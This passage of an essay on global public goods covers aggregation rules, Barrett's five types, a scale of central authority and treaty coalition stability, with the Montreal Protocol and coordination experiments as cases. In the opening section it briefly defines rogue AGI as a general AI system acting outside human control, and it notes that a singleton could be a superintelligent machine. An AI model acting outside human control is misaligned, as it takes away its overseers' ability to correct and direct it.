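# Types of global public good and how much central authority each needs, with applications to pandemics and rogue AGI

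## Public goods, the rules that add up contributions, and degrees of authority

In economics, a public good is a benefit that is non-rival (one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can shut anyone out of it). The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), illustrates both properties with star-gazing. One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from a neighbour's, and when a town dims its lamps, the sky improves for every resident, including those who did nothing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* lists fire protection as a local public good, national defence as a national one and climate mitigation as a global one, but cautions that the boundaries between kinds of goods are porous. For example, two people can watch the same film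 without using it up, but one can still block the other's view.

A global public good is a public good that benefits people in all or most countries. *Providing Global Public Goods* (Kaul et al., 2003) adds that the benefits also reach both rich and poor groups and even extend across generations, and that harms can spread in the same way. A pandemic is such a harm, so protection against pandemics is a global public good. So is protection against rogue AGI, an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level that acts outside human control. Each of these protections consists of many separate activities, and how much central authority the world needs to secure them depends largely on how the separate efforts combine.

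### Free riding, at home and among states

Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose ten countries can each spend one unit of money on a shared protection, and each unit spent gives every country a benefit worth 0.3. The total benefit of each unit is 3, but the country that spends it gets back only 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. A country considering only its own interest therefore spends nothing. If all ten reason this way, they get no protection, whereas if all ten paid, each would spend 1 and receive 3, for a net gain of 2.

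Inside a country the usual cure is compulsion. A state collects taxes for its army, some states conscript, and prosecutors go after people who dodge either duty. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, treats the state itself as an institution whose job is to overcome problems of this sort. (He grants that people do supply some public goods voluntarily and in abundance. Defence is not one of them.)

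No body above the states has comparable powers. The United Nations cannot tax. Its members owe it dues, but they chose to be members. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the United States could stay out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, by declining to ratify it. The World Health Assembly can adopt health regulations that bind all members of the World Health Organization by default, but a member can opt out by explicitly rejecting them. This default may well bring in some states that would never have bothered to sign, but participation is still voluntary.

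An agreement among sovereign states therefore has to be self-enforcing, because no authority above the states can punish anyone. This means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many for such an agreement or 200 can be few enough.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

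The ten-country example assumes that contributions add up, as economists long did without much thought. The economist Jack Hirshleifer dropped this assumption in 1983. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells his example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each islander builds a dike along one stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. Everyone's protection therefore equals the height of the lowest dike, and building higher than that adds no protection.

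Hirshleifer's name for the rule that turns separate contributions into the amount everyone gets was the social composition function. A shorter name is the aggregator. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n countries and X for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. Three aggregators then cover the simplest cases:

- Aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
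- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, 16 in total. The protection they get depends on how their contributions combine. It is 16 if efforts add up, 2 if the smallest contribution decides, and 9 if the largest decides.

Incentives depend more on what an extra unit of effort adds. If the country contributing 2 raises its effort to 3, the good rises from 16 to 17 under the sum and from 2 to 3 under the minimum, but stays at 9 under the maximum. If the country contributing 9 goes to 10 instead, the good again rises to 17 under the sum, stays at 2 under the minimum, and rises to 10 under the maximum. So a government with one spare unit of money can spend it anywhere under the sum, but should give it to the weakest contributor under the minimum and to the leader under the maximum. The minimum also removes the temptation to free ride,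 because a country that contributes less than the rest reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. Trust remains a problem, because no country wants to contribute a lot when a neighbour may contribute nothing.

Brooks objects, with good reason, that an islander can build a dike around his own land on all sides. Brooks takes a square island with two owners, each holding half. The coast of one half is as long as two sides of the square, and a full ring around that half is as long as three. If the first owner rings his land, he is safe whatever the second does, and the two now have different amounts of protection, which a weakest-link good rules out. Cooperation still helps, but the gain is now a shorter total length of dike. Building separately takes five side-lengths (three for the first owner, then two for the second, who can use the inner wall), while a common dike around the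 coast takes four. If they build the common dike, its lowest point again determines how well both are protected.

For other protections as well as dikes, whether the smallest contribution sets the overall level of protection depends on what each party can do for itself. A cheap private defence can make a weakest-link problem much milder. It is easy to choose an aggregator too quickly, based on how a problem looks, and then draw conclusions about authority that the facts do not support.

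### Between the extremes

Few real goods depend only on the smallest or only on the largest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, regard two intermediate kinds as common in cross-border cooperation, and their examples include dike building and atmospheric monitoring. The smallest contribution matters most in a weaker-link good and the largest in a better-shot good, but in both kinds the other contributions also help.

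One formula covers the whole range. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a function that raises each contribution to a power ρ, multiplies it by a weight, adds the results and takes the root. With equal weights of 1/n this is the power mean:

X = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

X approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ grows towards plus infinity. At ρ = 1, X is the average contribution, which is the sum divided by the number of countries. For the three countries above, X takes the following values.

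| ρ | Kind of good | Contributions 2, 5, 9 | Lowest adds one (3, 5, 9) | Highest adds one (2, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | Weaker link | 3.70 | 4.66 | 3.75 |
| 1 | Aggregate effort (as an average) | 5.33 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| 2 | Better shot | 6.06 | 6.19 | 6.56 |
| towards +∞ | Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

At ρ = −1, an extra unit from the lowest contributor adds nearly twenty times as much to the public good as an extra unit from the highest. At ρ = 2, an extra unit from the highest contributor adds between three and four times as much as one from the lowest.

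For contributions of 2, 5 and 9, weights of one instead of 1/n would give the true sum of 16 at ρ = 1, but at ρ = −1 they would give 1.23, which is less than the smallest contribution. Weights of 1/n keep the result between the minimum and the maximum, but at ρ = 1 they give the average instead of the sum. For a fixed number of countries, the average and the sum differ only by a constant factor, so comparisons between one country's extra unit and another's are the same with either.

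Hirshleifer's short correction to his original article, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), covers the lower half of the range, from the minimum to the sum, more neatly. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives them descending weights. If all the weights are one, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has weight one and the rest have zero, the result is the minimum. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 give 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, which is between the minimum of 2 and the sum of 16.

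The value of ρ also affects how predictable the outcome is. Cornes and Hartley show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, there is only one equilibrium when ρ is below one (and not zero), meaning one set of contributions from which no country would want to depart alone. When ρ is above one, there are typically several equilibria, which differ in who contributes. When ρ is negative, a weaker-link good can tolerate a low contribution from one country, but it falls to zero if any country contributes nothing.

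### Barrett's five types

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied this approach to world politics, using cases including asteroids, polio, international time and the climate. It distinguishes five types of global public good: single best effort, weakest link, aggregate effort, mutual restraint and coordination.

A "single best effort" good is the same as a best-shot good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, gives GPS and a missile system that diverts an asteroid as examples, since one capable country can build either for everybody. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus has to disappear from every country. Slowing climate change is an aggregate-effort good, which depends on countries' combined efforts, so it would make little difference if Monaco did nothing. Anomaly places these three types on a spectrum from goods that need one country to goods that need all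 of them, with aggregate effort in the middle.

Mutual restraint fits the spectrum less neatly. It protects people only if nobody does some harmful thing, such as releasing a pathogen. One can force it into the formulas by scoring each actor 1 for refraining and 0 for going ahead, then taking the minimum. But the contribution is now an omission, which may take very little effort, and the actors who have to refrain may be laboratories or individuals as well as states. People also disagree more about whether this type is a public good at all than they do about the others. Barrett counts global bans on cloning and genetic enhancement as examples. Anomaly accepts a ban on reproductive cloning, which most people oppose anyway, but rejects the rest because the framework's whole appeal lies in outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. That seems right, and it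 is a reason to count mutual restraint as a public good only when it protects against harms that almost nobody wants.

Coordination goods are relatively easy to provide. A common standard, such as a shared system of international time, is valuable because others use it. Suppose two countries can each adopt standard A or standard B, and each gains 2 if they match and nothing if they don't. Once both have adopted A, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties. They may disagree beforehand about which standard to pick, particularly if one has already built its equipment for B, but the disagreement ends once they choose. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) argues more generally that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

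Negotiators can benefit from looking for a coordination problem inside a harder one. Barrett suggests doing this for the climate in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. A treaty that limits emissions needs constant enforcement, but a treaty on adopting a new technology may not, if the technology becomes more attractive as more countries use it. Once enough countries have switched, the others follow out of self-interest. The difficulty is getting enough countries to switch first. Beyond this, coordination goods require a place to meet and a published standard, but no coercion.

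### A scale of authority

The other four types differ in how much power someone must have over the contributors. The working scale below is meant for comparing them and does not come from any of the works above.

| Level | Form of authority | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One provider acts alone | A householder keeps a lamp lit over a dark lane |
| 1 | Shared information and assurance | Friends planning a joint dinner tell one another what each will bring |
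| 2 | A coalition with inducements | Shopkeepers hire a night guard and offer newcomers a free first month |
| 3 | A near-universal treaty with verification and sanctions | A sports league that nearly every club has joined tests players for drugs and bans those who fail |
| 4 | Coercion without consent | Police stop a drunk driver who never agreed to the traffic laws |

A coalition, on level 2, is a group of states or firms that binds itself to supply a good without waiting for the rest. Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because sanctions on level 3 can also hit outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, threatened trade sanctions against states that stayed out once enough others had signed. Despite this heavy pressure, a state could in principle accept the loss of trade and stay out, so the treaty belongs on level 3. On level 4, actors can't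 escape a rule by refusing it. Universal enforcement applies rules to every relevant actor, including those that never consented, so it requires level 4 whenever some of them hold out.

The scale is rough because it combines how many actors a rule covers with how strongly it pressures them, and a small alliance with harsh penalties may have more effect than a universal treaty with weak ones. The scale also takes existing states as given. A national government can already coerce its own citizens, so a protection that needs level 4 inside each country may need a much lower level between countries, provided governments are willing to act.

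A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it, goes beyond any ordinary use of level 4. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic or dictatorial world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads until following it is in everyone's interest, provided that it directs behaviour closely enough. A singleton of that kind might need little visible coercion. In its usual forms, though, a singleton has level 4 authority that is general and secure. Level 4 can also be used without a singleton, as when several powerful states jointly force a single rule on an unwilling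 one.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Any singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and his later "vulnerable world" argument rests on a similar need for control. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, because there are no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Barrett has doubts about giving up sovereignty because peoples want different things and a world government would inevitably favour some over others.

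Both worries are reasons to use authority sparingly, so for each protection we need to find the lowest level of authority that actually provides it. Whether a good has been provided is clear when it is all or nothing, as eradication is. For goods that come in degrees, Barrett's benchmark is the amount that gives the world the largest total benefit after costs. An arrangement with a low level of authority that reaches most of that amount may be better than a perfect one that no state will accept.

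## Aggregate-effort goods: free riding and how large a coalition can hold

When contributions add up, no single country's contribution is essential. Suppose again that there are ten equal countries, but that each can supply one unit of protection, which costs it 4.5 and is worth 1 to every country. A country that supplies its unit loses 3.5 however many others supply theirs, so once more none of them supplies any.

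A treaty can improve on this, though often by less than its negotiators hope. The linear treaty model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* gives a precise prediction of how many countries will join.

### A treaty among ten equal countries

In the model, z countries supply the good. Each unit is worth b to a country that doesn't supply and d to one that does, and supplying costs c. A non-supplier therefore gets bz and a supplier gets dz − c. In the example, b and d are both 1 and c is 4.5. Each country first decides whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then jointly choose whether to supply, based on what gives them the most as a group. Finally, the remaining countries decide separately, and none of them supplies because a country deciding on its own is always better off not supplying.

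| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | All ten get together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (they choose not to supply) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

Four signatories would each lose 0.5 by supplying the good, so they supply nothing. Five would each gain 0.5, and their coalition holds because if one left, the other four would stop supplying and it would get 0 instead of 0.5. A sixth country has no reason to join, since it gets 5 outside and would get 1.5 inside. The treaty therefore stops at five members and secures half of the possible gain, most of which goes to the countries that stayed out. The model doesn't determine which five sign, but if the countries choose one after another, the first five stay out, leaving the last five to join.

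A treaty under which all ten countries stop supplying if any one leaves would not stop countries from leaving, because the threat is not credible. A country that left would fall from 5.5 to 0 if the others carried out the threat. But the other nine would each get 4.5 by continuing to supply and nothing by stopping, so they would continue, and the deserter would get 9.

Game theorists have long known that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players who interact repeatedly. Barrett objects that governments can always renegotiate, so a punishment works only if the punishers would still want to carry it out after a country lapsed. He tries a milder punishment, in which the lapsed country must supply alone for one period while the others hold back and get 1 each. In a coalition of five, resuming cooperation at once would give each of the others only 0.5, so they are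 willing to wait. In a coalition of six, it would give them 1.5 each, so they would rather forgive the lapse, and the limit is again five.

Cheating by members is a smaller problem than getting countries to participate. The three-step version of the model assumes that signatories always keep their promises, yet the coalition still has no more than five members. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a threat strong enough to keep countries in the treaty is also strong enough to stop them from cheating.

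Neither good compliance nor a long list of signatories therefore proves that a treaty has overcome free riding. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) explains that countries may all join an agreement precisely because it requires little of them. Each member then still supplies too little of the good.

### Large gains, small coalitions

When b equals d, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above c/d, the cost divided by the benefit. Changing only the cost in the ten-country example gives the following results.

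| Cost of a unit | Stable coalition | Gain per country if all ten supply | Share of the full gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

So stable coalitions tend to be small when the gains from cooperation are large. If contributing costs little, even two countries gain by doing it together, and a third can free ride on them. If a country's contribution costs it nearly as much as the whole world gains from it, the treaty is worthwhile only if every country joins, so none can free ride. In Barrett's most extreme example, each contribution costs the contributor 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1. All 150 countries then cooperate, for a net gain of 1 each.

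This depressing result depends on some strong assumptions. The countries are identical, each supplies either one unit or nothing, and every unit is worth as much as the last. Governments care only about their own payoff, and the only punishment available to members is to stop supplying the good.

Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If countries can adjust how much they supply, coalition members can encourage membership more precisely, by doing more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot and stick. The economists Karp and Simon have calculated how far costs would have to fall to support a coalition of any given size, so coalitions need not be small.

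A known danger point changes the problem much more. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) uses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues to show why. Six players received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, they kept what they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Only half of the ten groups reached the target, which Barrett thinks was almost certainly because the players could not talk to one another.

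Under a treaty, he argues, each of the six countries would pay €20 and keep €20. If one dropped out, the other five would cut their payments to €84 in total and keep €23.20 each. The dropout could then expect to end up with €4, whether it paid the missing €36 itself or faced the catastrophe, so no country leaves. But this argument requires everyone to know where the threshold is. When the threshold is uncertain, one country's extra effort improves the odds of avoiding the catastrophe only a little, and countries usually face the original dilemma again.

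### Minimum participation and leakage

Many treaties enter into force only when a set number of states have ratified them, so a country can sign without fear of having to contribute almost alone. In the ten-country example, a minimum of five would remove that fear. A minimum of ten would not bring in all ten, because if one country refused, the other nine would gain by lowering the minimum and going ahead without it. Most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires. Barrett infers that the clause usually helps countries to coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

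Leakage can also undermine a coalition. It occurs when members restrict a harmful activity and some of it moves to countries that have not joined, for example because a factory relocates or customers switch to foreign suppliers. Suppose that 30 percent of every member's cut reappears elsewhere. Each unit in the example is then worth 0.7 instead of 1, so each member of a coalition of five spends 4.5 to get back only 3.5. The coalition would need seven members for the effort to be worthwhile. One study found that the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the emissions of only some countries, shifted emissions to others. But *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* cites research in which broad international collaboration generally reduced this kind of displacement in forest conservation.

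Trade measures can counter both leakage and free riding. If members refuse to trade with outsiders in the restricted goods, producers have less reason to move and countries lose more by staying out. A loss of more than 3.5 would persuade any outsider in the example to join. But restricting trade usually also hurts the country that does it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. In his 1999 article, Barrett noticed that leakage can remove this doubt, because members who would otherwise lose business to outsiders have their own reasons to restrict trade with them.

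### Linking trade to a public good

Because trade takes place between pairs of countries, a government can raise a tariff against one partner without affecting the rest, whereas withholding a public good hurts everyone. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" on this basis in 2015. Its members would adopt the same carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. He assumed that non-members would agree beforehand not to retaliate.

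Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that promise hard to believe. In their model outsiders can retaliate, so a country that joins the club has a tariff war with each outsider, and a country that stays out has one with each member. Suppose that each tariff war costs a country 0.6 in the ten-country example. If eight others have joined, a country that joins has one tariff war instead of eight. It saves 4.2, more than the 3.5 it loses by supplying the good. If only seven others have joined, it would have two wars instead of seven and save only 3, so it would stay out.

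There are then two stable outcomes, in which either every country joins or none does. The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a government that thinks the others are as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out. If each tariff war costs only 0.3, even the last country outside would save just 2.7 by joining, so the trade link is useless.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the promising case, in which everybody joining is a stable outcome, with students at two German universities. Their four main treatments had 20 groups of five players each, playing for real money. In each of 25 rounds, split into five equal phases, players chose a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to hold back. Without the trade link, holding back always earned a player 3 more tokens than contributing. With the link, contributing earned more if enough of the other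 four players also contributed. At least three had to do so when the gains from trade were large, and all four when they were small.

Before each phase after the first, each group voted on whether to link. In half of the treatments, one vote in favor was enough, and every player remained free to contribute or not. In the other half, the group linked only if a majority large enough to reach the tipping point voted in favor, and those who had voted in favor then had to contribute throughout the phase.

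| Gains from trade | Votes needed to link | Groups linking at first vote | Players contributing in those groups | Groups linking at last vote | Players contributing in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 of 5 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Large | 3 of 5, binding | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Small | 1 of 5 | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Small | 4 of 5, binding | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

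In the opening phase, when no group could link, 40 to 46 percent of players contributed on average. Among groups still unlinked in the last phase, 17 to 36 percent did. So linking helped a great deal when it worked. When one player could impose linking, groups tried it early but often failed to coordinate, and in 15 of 18 such failures they kept failing or gave up. A binding majority took longer to form but almost always succeeded. On average, players earned more with a binding majority when the gains from trade were small, and it made no significant difference when they were large. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better with it in both cases.

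The commitment seems to have mattered at least as much as the vote. In two further treatments, a majority could impose the link without binding anyone to contribute, and groups did no better than when a single player decided. The published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority agreement and a commitment by that majority.

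Identical students playing for tokens differ greatly from governments with industries to protect, and the experiment assumed that trade would stay free if nobody linked it to anything. A failed attempt at linking could start a trade war, so it could harm real countries more than it harmed the students.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success, the Montreal Protocol, used all of these devices. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987 to reduce the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigeration. It bans trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and it entered into force only once enough countries had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this as a tipping arrangement like the one in their model, and they cite statistical work by the economist Ulrich Wagner showing that early ratifications caused later ones. When Russia signalled that it might not comply,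 the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that this worked. Members also reserved the right to ban products made with CFCs, but never needed to.

Every country has now ratified the protocol. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that its members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer should recover around mid-century worldwide and around 2066 over Antarctica, according to a 2024 UN Environment Programme speech carried in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*.

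The treaty's design deserves only part of the credit for this. Barrett estimates that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to them.

That is why rich members pay others to join. In the ten-country example, a sixth country needs 3.5 to be as well off inside the coalition as outside, and its contribution is worth 5 to the five existing members together. They would gain as a group by paying it, but each would prefer the other four to pay, so the payment is itself a good on which members can free ride. Barrett argued in 1999 that such payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. In the Montreal Protocol, they turned the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions into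 one of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. They also made the threat of trade restrictions fairer, since some poor countries had little to gain from the ban themselves.

The latest funding round suggests that it is still hard to get rich countries to pay. KT Press reported estimates that developing countries will need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, and the previous three-year budget was a record $965 million. Members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 settled on $695 million. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Pressure on national budgets may explain part of the gap, but the result is what one would expect if each donor hoped the others would give more.

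### Why climate treaties have done less

Climate negotiators have often taken the Montreal Protocol as their model, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had nothing comparable to Montreal's trade ban. Kyoto's negotiators focused on targets and timetables and gave little thought to who would join or what would happen to those who didn't. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites the need for a climate treaty to give countries incentives to ratify deep commitments, to stay in afterwards and to comply. Kyoto's incentives were weak on all three. A 2021 review, *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, quotes a verdict that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty" and notes that global emissions rose despite all the climate conferences.

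Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own contributions. An early draft included options for trade measures, but the final text doesn't link climate to trade. Barrett, in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, calls enforcement the biggest challenge for such agreements, partly because countries are tempted to free ride and partly because each may refuse to cut emissions without assurance that others will too.

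Barrett and Dannenberg also built a laboratory version of the Paris Agreement. In the game, as described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players agreed on a collective target for a common pot and pledged their own contributions, knowing only roughly how much they needed to avoid a catastrophe. According to Barrett's 2016 slides, targets were higher than pledges, and pledges were higher than contributions. When players reviewed one another's pledges, targets and pledges rose, but contributions did not.

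A climate treaty would have difficulty copying Montreal's trade ban, because nearly all production emits greenhouse gases. Members would have to charge for the emissions behind each imported product rather than just ban a few chemicals. In 1999, Barrett thought these charges would be virtually impossible to calculate. He also feared that sanctions this broad would endanger the trading system.

Narrower climate problems are easier to handle in this way. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extends the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced CFCs in many cooling systems and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 80 percent by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. allAfrica counted 176 of the protocol's 198 parties as having ratified the amendment by November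 2026. The other 22 include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine.

Countries may still emit the gases after ratifying. Atmospheric measurements of one of them, HFC-23, don't match the emissions that countries report. African organisations also complain of illegal and mislabelled refrigerants, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*.

### How much authority a sum requires

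The 22 countries outside the Kigali Amendment make its benefits smaller, but reductions elsewhere still help. The same is true in the ten-country example, where each country gets 10 if all supply, 9 if one refuses and 5 if half refuse. A coalition on level 2 of the authority scale can therefore supply part, and sometimes most, of an aggregate-effort good, using payments and modest trade advantages to attract new members. The Montreal Protocol, on level 3, supplied nearly the full amount.

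How much holdouts matter depends on their size and on leakage. One large holdout may matter more than ten small ones, and leakage, where an outsider takes over production that members give up, can cancel much of the members' effort. If neither problem applies, forcing the last country to take part adds only that country's share of the good. In the example that share is a tenth, which is a small gain for the level 4 authority needed to force it.

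## Weakest-link goods: assurance, and help for those who can do least

The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good for everyone, so if one of ten equal countries contributes nothing, the others can lose the whole good instead of a tenth of it. But each country also has a reason to contribute voluntarily, so strict enforcement may be less necessary than that risk suggests.

Suppose ten countries can each supply up to 10 units of protection. A unit costs its supplier 1, and every country gets 2 for each unit of the smallest contribution. If nine countries supply 6 units each, the tenth does best by also supplying 6. It then pays 6 and gets 12, for a net gain of 6. If it supplies only 5, it pays 5 and gets 10, for a net gain of 5. If it supplies 7, it pays 7 but still gets 12, so its net gain is again 5.

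It would also match them if they supplied 9 units, or 3, or none. Every level from 0 to 10 units is therefore an equilibrium if all ten countries supply it. They all prefer 10 units, which gives each a net gain of 10, so their interests don't conflict. But each will supply 10 only if it trusts every other country to do the same. This is the assurance problem. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) traces it to Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag only if all of them do their part, though any of them can catch rabbits alone.

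### Trust in large groups

Economists often study the problem with a game from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then earns, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
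|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Effort 1 is safe, since it pays $0.70 whatever the others do. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, and let p be the chance that all of them choose 7. Effort 7 then pays an average of 1.30p + 0.10(1 − p) dollars, which is more than $0.70 only if p is above one half. Choosing an effort between 1 and 7 doesn't help much, because each step up costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 only if everyone else goes at least as high. Each step is therefore worth taking only if the chance that they all do is above one half.

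With one partner, this takes only modest trust. With 14 others, a player who is 95 percent sure of each, independently, is only 49 percent sure of them all (0.95 to the power of 14), so the safe choice is slightly better. With 192 others, as each member of the United Nations has, a player would have to be about 99.6 percent sure of each.

The Texas A&M University students who played the game behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. According to Crawford, efforts in groups of 14 to 16 varied widely at first, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 percent of players were choosing effort 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 percent chose 7 immediately, rising to 96 percent by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The players evidently understood the game, since nearly all chose 7 when it carried no risk.

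Pairs did much better when they stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 percent of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds, whereas efforts drifted without a clear trend when players changed partners every round. A player with a fixed partner can choose a high effort now in the hope that the partner will raise theirs later. Governments also deal with the same partners for decades, but there are nearly 200 governments rather than two players.

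The rule for combining efforts matters as well as the size of the group. In a related set of games, a player's payoff depended on the group's median effort, and groups of nine nearly always settled on the median they started with. One cautious player can lower the minimum alone but hardly changes the median. Crawford illustrates the difference with a version that has only two effort levels, high and low. If players meet in random pairs, high effort gives a higher payoff as long as fewer than half of the population choose low. If everyone plays together, a single low choice makes low effort better for all.

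### Pledges, and thresholds nobody knows

Unlike governments, players in these experiments could not talk to one another. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested how much talking helps, with groups of ten students in Vienna. Each player had 20 tokens, and all ten lost €15 unless every player's contribution reached a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. The experimenters also ran versions in which the group's total contribution, rather than each player's, had to reach a threshold ten times as high.

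A contribution of 15 tokens cost a player €3.50, of which €0.75 came back through a small benefit that every token gave to everyone. When the threshold was 15, contributing 15 was therefore better for a player than contributing nothing if the chance that all nine others would also contribute 15 was above about 18 percent, compared with 50 percent in the Texas game. Even so, only 30 percent of the groups succeeded in the first round, which allowed no communication. Before the second round, each player pledged an amount and proposed a total for the group. These pledges were not binding, but 90 percent of the groups succeeded.

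Uncertainty about the threshold undid most of this. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold after pledges.

| Threshold per player | Smallest contribution decides | Total decides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

In theory, this uncertainty should do little harm to the provision of a weakest-link good. If the other nine players all contribute 17 tokens, the tenth still does best to contribute 17, so there is an equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20. But the uncertainty gives players more levels to choose from and more reason to doubt one another. Average contributions hardly changed, but in the widest range 5 percent of players gave nothing. At that rate, about four in ten groups of ten will contain at least one such player. In the experiment, four of the ten groups had someone who gave fewer than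 10 tokens, so they were certain to fail. Pledges still helped a little, since the average chance of success without them was 2 percent.

The right-hand column is more surprising, because Carlsson and colleagues found no significant fall in success when contributions add up and the threshold is uncertain. The previous section explained why uncertainty should bring free riding back in that case, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment success fell from 80 percent to 7 percent. Carlsson and colleagues' players largely kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to see others hold back, but the researchers are not sure that this explains the difference. With only eight to ten groups in each version, any single percentage is weak evidence. The harm from uncertainty under the weakest-link rule is easier to believe, because nobody else can make up for one low contribution.

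An organisation without any power to punish could help with both kinds of doubt by collecting and publishing pledges and by naming a target. With the widest range of possible thresholds, a target of 20 tokens each would have been enough wherever the threshold lay. The most common contribution was 15, which would have succeeded only 6 times in 11 even if everyone had given that much. The experiment didn't test whether players would have followed such a target.

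### When countries want different amounts

Pledges can't do much about a country that wants less of the good than the others. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, start from the level each country would choose if its choice alone determined how much of the good was provided. Without an agreement, no country will exceed its own stand-alone level, so the group can get no more than the lowest of these levels.

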